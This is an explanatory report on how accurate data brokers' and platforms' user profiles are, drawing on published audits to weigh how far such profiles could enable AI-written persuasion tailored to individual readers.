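# How accurate commercial user profiling is, and what that means for the risk of personalised manipulation

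## What a commercial user profile is and how its accuracy is measured

A commercial user profile is the set of traits that a company has recorded or guessed about a person, a device or an account. A typical profile holds an age band, a gender, a region and a list of interests. Companies keep profiles mainly because they buy or sell advertising, and an ad for running shoes earns more when runners see it. Political parties and charities use the same systems. Microtargeting is when any of these organisations sends different messages to small groups or individuals according to their traits.

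Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for every reader, which has raised fears of personalised manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. Someone who knew that a reader was lonely, in debt and distrustful of doctors could have an AI system write for that reader. But they would first need to know these things, and the companies that sell such information are often wrong. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) found that some companies' labels picked out the right people less often than a random draw would have. How worried should anyone be about AI that tailors persuasion to traits that companies often guess wrongly?

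The usefulness of a label depends on more than how often it is right. A label that is wrong about most of the people who carry it can still be very useful for finding a rare kind of person, and one that is right 85% of the time can give its buyer almost no information.

### Who holds the profiles

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube ask people to log in so they can link a person's activity on several devices to one account. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered nine companies to describe their data practices, among them Meta, YouTube, Reddit and the owner of TikTok. In its staff report, the FTC (2024) counted between five and 135 "user metrics" per service, with an average of 28. These metrics measure activity, such as how many messages a user has sent. Most of the companies also inferred things that users had not told them, usually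 age, gender or interests. Companies that took in data from outside could not always say what they had. Some gave the agency only broad categories, while others provided spreadsheets with thousands of user attributes.

Much of that outside data comes from data brokers, companies that compile and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers collect browsing records through code on other companies' websites and add offline sources. They mostly sell audience segments, which are groups offered for ad targeting under labels such as "male, 25 to 54". In 2023 the news site The Markup analysed a May 2021 list of 650,000 segments from 93 suppliers, which the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl had found on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's ad platform. Many labels were mundane ("Dunkin Donuts Visitors"), but some described traits a manipulator could exploit, such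 as "Receptive to emotional messaging" and "Neuroticism - Easily Deflated". Some rows were lists of topics that advertisers wanted to keep their ads away from, not groups of people. The file named segments but listed no individuals, so it shows that sellers offered these groups but not whether the people in them fit the labels.

Advertisers also hold profiles of their own customers. Data that a company collects from people it deals with is called first-party data, and data it buys from someone else is called third-party data. One profile can contain both. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and received a 32-page file. It included scores for his shopping habits and a label from the credit agency Experian, "Tough Times", which Experian's marketing used for older, poorer single people in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married, and he said the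 household income figures were "way off". He suspected that the label was related to the low-income area around the store where he shopped.

Items in a profile can also be classified by how they came about, regardless of who holds them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes provided, observed and inferred data in its *Guidelines 08/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2021). The IAB, the ad industry's trade body, makes nearly the same distinction in *Data Segments* (2015), but uses "declared" instead of "provided".

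Declared data is what a person actively states, such as the birth date on a sign-up form. Observed data comes from using a service or device, such as pages visited, posts liked, and the phone's location. Inferred data is what a company concludes from the other two. If someone likes a post, the like is observed, and the conclusion that the person enjoyed the post is inferred. Declared data can be wrong because people misstate facts such as their age. A log of page visits may be correct for a laptop but not show which family member was using it. An inference can be wrong because of errors in the underlying data, or because the company draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

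A buyer usually cannot tell which kind of data a label is based on. An advertiser who buys a segment of "young mothers" does not really know how those users got into it, according to *IAB Tech Lab Releases Data Transparency Standard*, an article in the trade publication AdExchanger about a 2019 scheme to label segments with their origins. The scheme went largely unused for years. Yahoo became the first buying platform to adopt it in January 2025 (AdExchanger, *Yahoo Is The First DSP To (Finally) Adopt The IAB Tech Lab's* labels).

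### One visit, from cookie to ad

The Markup explains how the ad trade works with a case like that of a woman who opens a news article about depression because a close friend has it.

Her profile began earlier, on other websites. One of them carried a data broker's code, which stored a cookie (a small file with an identifying number) in her browser. Other sites carry the same code, so the broker receives the same number from each and can link her visits. According to a measurement that Neumann and colleagues cite, 90% of the top 500 websites sent visitor information to at least one outside company in 2016. Google planned for years to remove such third-party cookies from its Chrome browser, but decided in 2024 to leave them on by default. Phone apps use an advertising identifier for much the same purpose, though Apple now makes apps ask users for permission to read it.

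Each company sets its own cookie number, so companies have to match their numbers to recognise the same browser, which is called cookie syncing. A data management platform, a database that connects brokers with ad buyers, works out which numbers belong to the same browser and refreshes the attached traits every day or two. On social platforms, an advertiser uploads a customer list, often with the email addresses scrambled into codes, and the platform looks for matching accounts. Matching can attach a trait to the wrong device, or to the right device but the wrong person. Neumann and colleagues found that brokers' gender labels were less often correct in households with children, which they attributed partly to several people sharing a device.

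The broker then guesses the reader's traits from her browsing. Visits to beauty sites suggest a woman, and visits to retirement sites suggest an older person. Brokers use both simple rules and machine learning, and they keep the details secret. Suppose the reader opens a few articles about depression because her friend has it, and the broker puts her number into a segment called "Health & Fitness::Depression (audience interest)". The label is true in the sense that she has been reading about depression, but an advertiser will be tempted to take it as a sign that she is depressed.

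Then she opens the article, which has an empty ad slot. The publisher's ad software sends an exchange a bid request with the page's address, the size of the slot, her device's identifier, her internet address and often her rough location. The exchange passes this to companies that may want to bid. The digital-rights group EFF puts the number of recipients in the thousands, while the FTC's technology staff wrote in December 2024 that a single auction could have dozens of bidders. One bidder, an agency working for a maker of antidepressants, finds her identifier in the depression segment and offers the most. The ad appears within milliseconds.

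The losing bidders in an ad auction also receive the user's data. In a case announced in 2024, the FTC alleged that the broker Mobilewalla had kept data from auctions it lost, although the exchanges forbade any use of it outside advertising. Data from one visit can therefore be used to build later profiles.

An ad for a bought segment can reach only browsers that are online during the campaign, that the broker has classified, and that the buying platform can find on the sites it works with. Neumann and colleagues draw these three groups as overlapping circles. The area where all three overlap may cover only a small part of the people the advertiser wanted to reach.

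### Hit rate, base rate, lift and coverage

Coverage is the share of people for whom a data broker's profile lists at least one trait. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a broker with such profiles for 500 has 50% coverage. The other 500 block cookies or never visit a site with the broker's code.

In this town 800 people, or 80%, follow some sport. This is the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the trait. The broker sells a "sports interested" segment of 200 people, of whom 170 follow a sport. The hit rate is the share of people given a label who have the trait, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. Lift is the hit rate divided by the base rate, here 85 divided by 80, or about 1.06. A lift of 1 means the label is no more accurate than picking people at random.

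The broker also sells a segment of people who are expecting a baby. Only 20 people in the town are expecting one. The segment has 50 members, and 10 of them really are expecting.

| | Follows a sport | Expecting a baby |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait, out of 1,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Base rate | 80% | 2% |
| People in the segment | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, people with the trait | 170 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 20% |
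| Lift | 1.06 | 10 |
| Hits in a random draw of the same size | 160 | 1 |
| People with the trait outside the segment | 630 | 10 |

A sports shop that pays for the first segment gets 170 fans, ten more than it would get from a random draw of the same size. A pram shop that pays for the second gets ten expectant parents instead of one, so it will probably buy the segment again, even though four out of five labels are false. Part of the difference in lift arises because a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 1.25 for sport in this town and 50 for pregnancy. Real segments show a milder form of the same pattern. In tests by Neumann and colleagues, brokers' sports labels were right 87.4% of the time with a lift of 1.30, while their labels for people aged 35 to 44 were right 32% of the time with a lift of 1.77.

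Lift is the right measure for someone trying to find people with a trait, but the hit rate matters more to someone who wants to tailor a message to that trait. In the invented town, a message that plays on the fears of expectant parents would go to 40 people who are not expecting a child. A would-be manipulator with a high lift and a low hit rate could find targets effectively, but would often be wrong if they addressed each one as if the trait were certain.

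Many audits use "accuracy" to mean the hit rate, but in statistics it usually means the share of all answers, yes and no, that are correct. If 20 of a town's 1,000 people were expecting a baby, a broker who labelled nobody as expecting would be 98% accurate by the statistical definition without identifying any of the 20.

Hit rates can also mislead when they are reported without coverage. The broker could cut its sports segment to 40 season-ticket buyers and be right about practically all of them, but it would then miss about 760 of the town's 800 fans. A company may also see a lot of data and infer very little from it. In *Privacy in targeted advertising*, Ullah, Boreli and Kanhere (2020) ran 1,200 apps on test phones over eight days to see what interests Google would derive from them. With 1,143 of the apps, the phones' interest profile stayed at "Unknown".

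### Where accuracy audits go wrong

To measure a hit rate, an auditor needs to know whether the labels are true, and almost always finds out by asking the people labelled. Neumann and colleagues matched brokers' cookies for four weeks with those of Pureprofile, a company that pays its members to fill in surveys, and checked each label against the member's answers. People do not always answer truthfully or carefully. Some children, for example, enter a false age to get past a social platform's minimum. Small errors of this sort hardly affect the figures for a common trait, but they can badly distort those for a rare one. If one in a hundred of the 980 townspeople who are not expecting a baby ticked the box by mistake, there would be about ten false answers alongside the 20 true ones, and about a third of the people recorded as expecting a baby would not be.

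Panels also differ from the public, because their members have agreed to be tracked and to answer questions for small sums. This matters most when an auditor measures the hit rate inside a panel but takes the base rate from somewhere else. Neumann and colleagues did this for gender when they compared the brokers' hit rate for men with the male share of the general population, about half. If 60% of a panel's members were women, a broker that assigned gender by tossing a coin would be correct for about 40% of the people it labelled men. That is exactly chance for this panel, but it would look worse than chance against a base rate of 50%. Taking the base rate from the panel itself avoids this error.

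Accuracy estimates from small samples are imprecise. In the test of labels for men aged 25 to 54, one broker's result was based on 63 cookies and another's on 9,004. With 63 cookies, a measured hit rate of 27% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 38%. The base rate was 26.5%, so that broker may have been much worse or much better than chance.

Interests are harder to audit than age because they have no agreed definition. Neumann and colleagues counted a panel member as interested in travel if the person wished to travel at least once, for business or pleasure, or wanted to read about travel. Most people would meet that test. For the base rate they used the share of Australians who own a passport, 56%, which gave a lift of 1.30. They deliberately chose low base rates to avoid treating the brokers too harshly, and they list the difficulty among the study's limits. If 80% of the public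 would have met the panel's test, the same labels would have had a lift of 0.91, which is worse than picking people at random. The psychological segments in the Xandr file are even harder to audit. An auditor of "Easily Deflated" would first have to choose a personality test, and would then be measuring how well the segment agrees with that test.

An auditor cannot test brokers' accuracy by checking whether they agree, because their records mark only the presence of a trait, not its absence. If one broker labels a cookie "sports interested" and another does not, the second may disagree or may have no information either way.

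On platforms, the profile a user can see may differ from the one that decides which ads they get. Google lists inferred traits in its ad settings, and Meta shows users the ad topics it has assigned to them. The FTC studied nine companies and saw only one that let users download data showing how the company had categorised them for ad targeting. Even a complete list of categories would omit the predictions used in ad delivery optimisation, in which the platform automatically chooses who sees an ad based on their predicted response, not on labels the advertiser picked. Asking users to grade the listed categories therefore measures the accuracy of the list, and the targeting may be more or less accurate.

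### What the fear assumes

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and with what effect. For personalised manipulation, it runs roughly as follows. Somebody who wants to change minds, perhaps a seller, a campaign or a government, collects or buys data about many people. They link the records to the right person, infer a trait that makes that person easier to sway, and deliver a message fitted to the trait. The message then changes what the person thinks or does by more than the best single message sent to everyone would have done, and this difference is the personalisation gain. The consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) gives the advertisers' version of the idea, "the better the fit, the higher the reception rate", and warns of messages designed to exploit a person's vulnerabilities at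 a receptive moment. In this model, every step has to work. Suppose that a broker covers half of the people a campaign wants and labels 40% of those correctly, and that delivery reaches 60% of the correctly labelled people. Then 12 people in 100 receive the message written for them, and it may still not persuade them. These numbers are invented, and the calculation may overstate how well the public is protected, because some steps can be bypassed. A platform can send a message to whoever responds to it without identifying any trait, and a chatbot can learn the trait by talking to the person.

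## How accurate data brokers' profiles are

The claim that brokers' labels can be worse than a random draw comes from three field tests that Neumann and colleagues ran in 2016. Part of that result depends on a mismatched base rate. Researchers have since found that accuracy varies widely with the kind of record. For example, a broker that can hardly tell men from women by their browsing may well know the year of birth of someone whose name and address the buyer supplies.

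### Three field tests in 2016

Neumann and colleagues first ran a real ad campaign through six ad-buying platforms, companies whose software bids for ad space on an advertiser's behalf. They asked each platform to show a charity's ad 100,000 times to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia, ideally once to each man. The platform's own staff ran the campaign, choosing which brokers' data to use and which websites to advertise on. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then worked out who had seen the ads, using its panel and data from Facebook. On average, 59% of the ads went to men in the right age band, with 72% for the best platform and 40% for the worst. About 26.5% of internet users were men of that age, so the campaigns reached them a little over twice as often as random ads would have.

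This result does not show how much the brokers contributed. A platform can find men by buying space on sites that men read, without using a broker's label. The platforms also differed in general competence. The two platforms with the lowest hit rates showed 5.0% and 6.5% of their ads to bots, compared with 1.4% for the best one. Nielsen had information on only some of the viewers, and Neumann and colleagues could not find out how it had sampled them.

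They therefore left out the ad platforms and checked the brokers' labels directly against what members of the Pureprofile survey panel had said about themselves. Fourteen brokers sold a label for men, which was right 42.3% of the time on average, ranging from 25.7% for the worst broker to 62.7% for the best. For eleven brokers, they could also check a label for men of roughly the campaign's age group, which was right 24.4% of the time. They then did the same for interests.

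| What the researchers tested | Average hit rate | Base rate they used | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25 to 54, whole ad campaign | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Men 25 to 54, brokers' labels alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Men | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Age 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Age 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Age 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
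| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

### The two results below chance

Two rows in the table have a lift below 1, and in both the base rate is doubtful.

For men aged 25 to 54, Neumann and colleagues explain in a note that they mostly had to check for men aged 25 to 44, because the right age tier was not available. The 26.5% base rate still counts men up to 54. By the study's own figures, people aged 25 to 34 and people aged 35 to 44 each make up about 18% of internet users. If half of them are men, then men aged 25 to 44 are about 18% of all users, and a hit rate of 24.4% gives a lift of about 1.36. Some of the brokers may have been tested on the wider band, which would raise the proper base rate. But it would reach 24.4% only if about three quarters of the checks had used the wider band, and according to the note those checks were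 a minority. The labels were probably somewhat better than chance.

The result for gender is harder to settle, because the 50% comes from the general population, not the panel. The brokers' average would equal chance if 42% of the panel's members were men. A skew of that size is quite possible. In a later American test by some of the same researchers, men made up 49% of randomly chosen website visitors who answered a survey, but between 31% and 45% of the people whom brokers had labelled.

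A skewed panel alone cannot explain why one broker scored 25.7% and another 62.7%, because all the brokers labelled members of the same panel. But each broker saw different members, which could affect its score. A broker with its code on parenting sites would see mostly women, so a random guess of "male" would be right less often. To measure how much each broker's labels improved on chance, an auditor would need the share of men among the panel members that broker could see. The averages also count every broker equally, although one supplied almost half of the cookies. Pooling all the cookies gives a hit rate for men of about 44%. The safest conclusion is that the gender labels were close to chance on average, and that a buyer could not tell which broker was most accurate.

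The high hit rates for interests have the opposite problem, and the fitness result is as doubtful as the travel one. The 48% base rate is the share of Australians who exercise enough to benefit their health, but panel members only had to want to read about fitness to count as interested in it. Many people read about exercise and do little of it, so the lift of 1.71 is probably too high. The lifts for age, 1.07 to 1.77, are the most reliable of the brokers' results because age has a clear definition, though their base rates also come from outside the panel.

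### What targeting costs

An advertiser who uses broker data pays for the data and for the companies that apply it. Neumann and colleagues put the price of a thousand ordinary display ads at $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. The data alone cost $1.33, almost as much as the $1.36 the website received for the space. A thousand video ads cost $18.90 with targeting and $11.98 without.

Based on the figures from the campaign test, reaching a thousand men of the right age with display ads would cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without it. With video ads, it would cost about $32 with targeting and $45 without. Targeting therefore saves money when ad space is expensive, because the data costs the same but avoids more spending on ads shown to the wrong people.

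Targeting breaks even when the lift equals the ratio of the two prices, which is about 2.5 for display ads and 1.6 for video. The campaigns reached 2.23, enough for video but not for display. The brokers' labels for a single trait averaged 1.35, which would lose money in both formats. But all of these traits are common, and labels for rarer traits could have a higher lift.

### Looking for IT decision-makers

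In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tested labels for people who choose or pay for their employer's computer equipment. Working with a large IT brand in the United States between September 2019 and April 2020, they bought segments from five leading brokers. Two brokers sold lists of named people, about 24 million in all, with their jobs, locations and email addresses or phone numbers. The other three sold sets of cookies classified by secret methods.

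To recognise these people later, the brand bought more than 102 million ads carrying a tracking code. When someone from a segment visited one of a network of websites and apps, including *Time* magazine, they had to answer a short survey to unlock the content. It asked whether they identified their company's IT needs, selected suppliers or signed contracts. The researchers put the same questions to 600 randomly chosen visitors.

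Of the random visitors, 16.0% had at least one of these tasks. The shares in the two segments from named lists were 18.2% and 16.1%, not statistically different from the random visitors' share. The shares in the three cookie segments were 9.5%, 9.4% and 11.0%, which together were significantly lower than the random visitors' share.

Part of the gap comes from which people brokers can reach. Half of the random visitors used a browser that blocks third-party cookies, compared with between 7% and 28% of the people in the segments. The segments were also older. At least 35% of the people in each were 65 or over, against 20% of the random visitors, and retired people do not buy computers for a company. The brokers may therefore have classified people better than the comparison suggests, because they were choosing from a group with fewer decision-makers. Even so, the IT brand paid extra and reached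 no more buyers. Some samples are also small, with only 81 answers for one segment and 42 for another.

The websites' own data identified decision-makers better than the brokers' data did. Among men who had given their age as 45 to 64, 23.4% were decision-makers. The share was 28.2% among people who said they regularly read technology articles and 41.8% among those who said they read business articles, more than two and a half times the random rate. Only about 100 people took part in the test of reading habits, and it only simulated targeting because the network was not selling such segments at the time. Data on reading interests typically cost about $0.81 per thousand ads, compared with about $2.25 for the cookie segments.

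### Records tied to a name

Brokers also keep records about named people, and a buyer who already has a name and address can get much better information than a buyer of cookies.

Until April 2021, the credit agency Experian ran a web page where marketers could upload a list of people and buy facts about them. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński used the page to check Experian's data against North Carolina's public voter register. They chose 8,930 voters from each of four ethnic groups, uploaded their names and addresses, and bought their birth years for about one and a half cents each. The register is a good standard of comparison because voters state their own age and can face criminal charges for lying.

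Kaplan and colleagues found that Experian's birth year was correct to within a year for 64% of white voters, 59% of Black voters, 55% of Asian voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. For the rest, it was wrong, missing or not marked as exact. Counting Experian's estimates as well raised the figures to 71% for white voters and 62% for Hispanic voters.

A random guess between 18 and 94 would come within a year only about 4% of the time, so Experian's lift was above 12 even for the group it covered worst. The cookie labels in the 2016 tests put people in the right ten-year band only about a quarter to a third of the time. A name with an address identifies a person much more reliably than a cookie does, and people state their birth year on many forms, so brokers don't have to work it out from browsing.

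Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, studied broker records that Facebook had linked to its own accounts by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Facebook offered these records to advertisers until October 2018. In 2017, about 90% of the American accounts that advertisers could reach had at least one trait from a broker. The share was 81% in Australia, 74% in the United Kingdom and 48% in Japan.

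Coverage through cookies is far lower. *Algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) lists how many people in a panel of 35,000 each broker in the 2016 gender test had a prediction for. Eight of the fourteen brokers had one for fewer than 600 people (under 2%), and the largest had one for 41%. These numbers match the sample sizes for the label "male", so they may leave out everyone labelled female. Even if the true figures were twice as high, most of the brokers would have had no gender prediction for most of the panel.

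Facebook did not show users what data brokers had supplied about them, so Venkatadri and colleagues used targeted ads to check whether the records were right. They recruited volunteers and bought a separate ad for each of the 507 broker traits on offer in the United States. Each ad contained a harmless-looking code number, and Facebook would show it only to volunteers whose records listed that trait. A browser extension collected the codes, and a survey then asked each volunteer how accurate the traits were.

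The 183 people who finished rated 1,432 traits. They called 40.6% of them completely accurate and 40.5% not at all accurate, with the rest in between. Accuracy depended on the type of information:

| Type of trait | "Not at all accurate" | "Completely accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 26.1% | 48.2% |
| Home ownership, type and value | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| Income, net worth and savings | 47.2% | 26.4% |
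| Investments | 56.0% | 26.0% |
| Cars | 60.7% | 26.6% |

Venkatadri and colleagues suggest that purchase data was the most accurate because loyalty cards record purchases directly. Some errors were large, such as classing an unemployed student as a top executive and a few non-drinkers as likely buyers of alcohol. The volunteers were mostly under 45 and none was over 64. The study also has no base rates, which matters for a trait like "coupon user" that brokers had attached to about 100 million Americans. Most people who use coupons now and then would agree with that label, but it would distinguish them from very few others.

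### Who brokers profile badly

The accuracy of Experian's records varies by age and income as well as ethnicity. Kaplan and colleagues found that Experian had the correct birth year for only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26, but for 80% of white voters over 57. The year was correct for 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest areas and 67% of white voters in the least poor areas.

Kaplan and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, income and ethnicity, which are related. For a white man of average age in an area with average poverty, the model gives a 40% chance that Experian's record is wrong or missing. For a Hispanic man of the same age in the same kind of area, the chance is about 55%. They describe this as an 83% higher risk, but 83% is the increase in the odds, and the probability rises by about 15 percentage points. They suspect that credit history explains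 much of the pattern, because Experian began as a credit agency and has fewer records on people who have never borrowed.

Venkatadri and colleagues also found that coverage was lower in poorer counties. The broker Acxiom covered at least 80% of Facebook users in 64% of American counties, but in only 14% of counties in the poorest tenth.

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining five field tests with data from 15 brokers. People with higher incomes and people in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more often right. Race, gender, type of job and household also mattered in many cases, though the pattern varied by country. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, although they did affect who had a profile. This fits the doubt about the 2016 gender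 test, where some of the spread between the best and worst brokers may come from the different people they covered. Price was no guide to quality either, Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, which covers a seminar Tucker gave about this research.

Poorer people spend less time online and own fewer devices, so brokers have less data about them. Tucker thinks fragmented records may matter even more than missing ones. Wealth predicted whether a broker had someone's background right, but was a weaker predictor of whether it had their interests right. If missing browsing data were the main problem, wealth should matter most for interests, because brokers infer them from browsing. Background facts depend more on joining records from different sources, which is harder for people who move often or change phone numbers.

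These audits' results on age and other background traits suggest that a manipulator looking for people in financial trouble would be buying data about the group brokers know least well, though none of the audits tested labels for debt or distress. Older homeowners with settled addresses are much easier to look up. Tucker notes that gaps in the data can protect people from unwelcome attention, such as a government's, but also make it harder to get a loan or pass an identity check.

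### Why the labels are wrong

Specialised companies, as well as the platforms, match lists of names to cookies or accounts. In their study of IT decision-makers, Neumann and colleagues tested this matching by uploading 100,000 of the brokers' profiles to Google, Facebook and two matching companies. Google matched 12.3% of the profiles, Facebook 20.0%, and the two matching companies 75.2% and 55.3%.

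The researchers then removed the postal addresses and phone numbers from the list and added five digits to every email address, so that only the names were still usable. Google, Facebook and one of the matching companies now found fewer than 1% of the people. The other company still reported matches for 74.0%. It must have been linking many of these profiles to people who shared a name, or to nobody in particular. Buyers find a high match rate attractive, but here it was a sign of careless matching. The researchers could not say which company had handled the lists in the ad campaign, so the experiment shows a weakness in the trade but does not prove that it caused the poor results.

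The lists were also unreliable. For a sample of 1,354 people, the researchers searched for each person online and compared the broker's entry with the person's LinkedIn page. The name and employer agreed for about 70% of them, the location for 22% to 26%, and the job title for only 16% to 17%. Some of the mismatches may be false alarms, since a computer did the comparing and two people can describe the same job in different words. People also forget to update LinkedIn. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain a mismatch rate of over 80% for job title, the one fact that mattered in this campaign.

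Old data is an obvious possible cause of errors, and Venkatadri and colleagues tried to measure how many it explains. They asked their volunteers whether traits that were not completely accurate had been true in the past. For 24% of these traits, the volunteers answered yes or probably. For example, brokers still listed some volunteers as buyers of children's food or pet products, though the children or pets were no longer around. About three quarters of the errors therefore had other causes.

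Neumann and colleagues attributed some of the errors on gender to shared devices. The label "male" was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. This gap could also arise without any sharing if the panel members with children were mostly mothers, because the label "male" would then be wrong more often in those households. Errors also occur when identifiers pass from one person to another. Tucker cites an estimate that almost 35 million American phone numbers get a new owner every year, and some people have found their records merged with those of a stranger who previously had their number.

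Brokers' pricing makes all of this worse, because they charge by the thousand ads and so earn more from bigger segments. Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive who now works for the watchdog Check My Ads, told The Record that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one (*'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*). A broker can sell that listing to both parties and would lose a sale by removing either label. The buyer has no easy way to find out which label is wrong.

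### Whether the data has improved

The hit rates in these audits come from data at least five years old. Since then, Facebook has dropped its broker categories and more browsers block third-party cookies. In 2024 Neumann told The Record that the quality of many brokers' profiles "shows no improvement over what we measured eight years ago". He gave no new figures, but he has probably audited more brokers than anyone else.

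People in the industry were hardly more positive. Scott McKinley, who evaluated brokers' data while he worked at Nielsen, told The Record that "it was half wrong all the time". He now runs Truthset, which sells checks on data quality, so he has a commercial reason to make the data look bad. Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, has the opposite interest, but he called his company's inferences "informed guesses".

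### Precise location records

Augustine Fou, an independent researcher on cybersecurity and ad fraud, told The Record that location data was the big exception to this inaccuracy. He cited cases where it had exposed a Catholic priest's private life, women's visits to reproductive health clinics, and secret military bases.

A phone records its location, so a broker does not have to guess it. These records can also identify the phone's owner. A phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another usually belongs to someone a buyer could name using public records, even if the file contains only an advertising ID. The matching errors that make many cookie segments inaccurate matter much less for location data.

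This applies only to positions recorded by the phone, such as those from satellite navigation. The locations that brokers list for people can be as inaccurate as anything else they sell. Those on the IT lists disagreed with LinkedIn about three times out of four. Joshua Lowcock, a marketing executive, told The Record that one large broker listed him as living in New Jersey when his home was in Connecticut, and another placed him on a vacant block in New York.

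Fou's evidence is a set of cases in which the data was right, and such cases make the news for that reason. They prove that location records can expose individuals, but they do not provide a hit rate to compare with those for age or income. Location records also do not show why someone visited a place. A patient, a nurse and a courier may all go to the same clinic in the same week, and a broker that puts all three in a segment of patients is guessing why they went. However, phones also record how often people go and how long they stay, which would be enough to tell many of them apart.

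## How accurate the profiles shown by Google and Facebook are

Google and Facebook have an advantage over data brokers because most of their users log in, and many gave their birth date and gender when they opened their accounts. Both companies also let users see part of their own profile, so researchers can ask people whether it fits them. Researchers who did this found that Google usually has a person's age and gender right, but that both companies list many interests that people do not have.

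### Gender and age on Google

The earliest of these audits is by Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*. In October 2014 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to copy the contents of their Google Ad Settings page into a survey and state their real age and gender. The page gave one guess for ads on Google's own services and another for ads that Google places on other websites. Of the 481 usable answers, 397 came from people who were logged in to Google and 84 from people who were not. The results for the web-wide guesses were:

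| | Right | Wrong | No guess | Hit rate when Google guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logged in | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Age band, logged in | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |
| Gender, logged out | 21% | 5% | 74% | 81% |
| Age band, logged out | 11% | 11% | 79% | 50% |

The two logged-out hit rates are very rough, because Google guessed gender for only 22 of these people and age for only 18 of them.

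Men made up 60% of the logged-in group. By the study's counts, the label "female" was correct about 92% of the time, a lift of 2.3, and the label "male" about 89% of the time, a lift of 1.5. Both labels were far better than the brokers' labels for men in the 2016 tests, which were close to chance.

Much of this accuracy may come from what users told Google, since Tschantz and colleagues point out that logged-in users may have given it their details directly. Farke and Golla (2023) report in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* that by 2022 Google described the age and gender on the page as self-reported. Logged-out users are the better test of what Google could infer from browsing alone, and it made no guess for most of them.

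### Why blanks matter

A company that leaves doubtful cases blank gives up coverage to keep its hit rate high. If Google had guessed at random for the 18% of logged-in people whose gender it left blank, it would have been right for about half of them. Its coverage would have risen to 100%, but its hit rate would have fallen from 90% to about 83%.

How many profile fields a company leaves blank depends on how much money it loses from a wrong guess. Brokers earn more from bigger segments, whereas Google often gets paid only when someone clicks, so Google has more reason to avoid a bad match. Blank fields also help anyone who wants to tailor a message, because they can send a general version to people without a label.

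Most brokers in the 2016 gender test also had a prediction for only a small part of the panel, but a broker often lacks a prediction because it has never come across the browser. Google had code on more than 80% of websites, so it had probably seen most of the logged-out users somewhere. Tschantz and colleagues could only conjecture why it made so few guesses about them. One possibility they raise is that Google can see or interpret less of people's browsing than some fear.

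Blanks also complicate comparisons between audits. *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) checked the same page in late 2022. For a week, a browser extension fetched the page after every fifth website that each of 158 Americans visited. Google listed a gender for 97% of them and an age for 92%, and these were right 95% and 89% of the time. With blanks left out in the same way, the 2014 figures were 90% for gender and 80% for age. Reitinger and colleagues call their result much more accurate than the 2014 one, but they put the 2014 accuracy at no more than about 75%, a figure that counts every blank as an error.

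Coverage may hardly have changed either. Reitinger and colleagues left out 42 people whose page showed no data, probably because they had signed out or turned off personalised ads. If these 42 people are included, Google listed a gender for about 77% of participants, compared with 72% of all 481 people in 2014.

In the 2022 study, errors were more common in some groups than in others. Google misclassified all four non-binary participants for whom it listed a gender. It also put eight of the 29 people aged 18 to 24 in an older age band, and all four of its errors about people aged 25 to 34 were overestimates too. Some of these participants may have claimed to be older when they opened their accounts as children, though the researchers did not ask. Both audits relied on paid online workers, who tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than the public. No newer audit of Google's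 age and gender labels appears to exist, and Google replaced the page soon after the 2022 study.

### Hundreds of interests per person

Interests are a different matter, because few people ever tell a platform what all their interests are. Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, in *Quantity vs. Quality*, collected the interest lists of 220 people in early 2018, 82 of them students at a Pakistani university and 138 of them online workers in the United States. A browser extension copied each person's lists from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, Oracle's BlueKai and Nielsen's eXelate. The lists differed enormously in length:

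| Company | Average number of interests per person |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 524 |
| BlueKai | 422 |
| Google | 42 |
| eXelate | 9 |

The extension then picked 20 interests from each person's Google, Facebook and eXelate lists and asked how interested the person was in each, on a five-point scale. Participants chose one of the top two points, meaning strong interest, for only 27% of the interests. Even if the middle point counts as relevant, just over half of the participants found fewer than half of their listed interests relevant. No company did better than the others.

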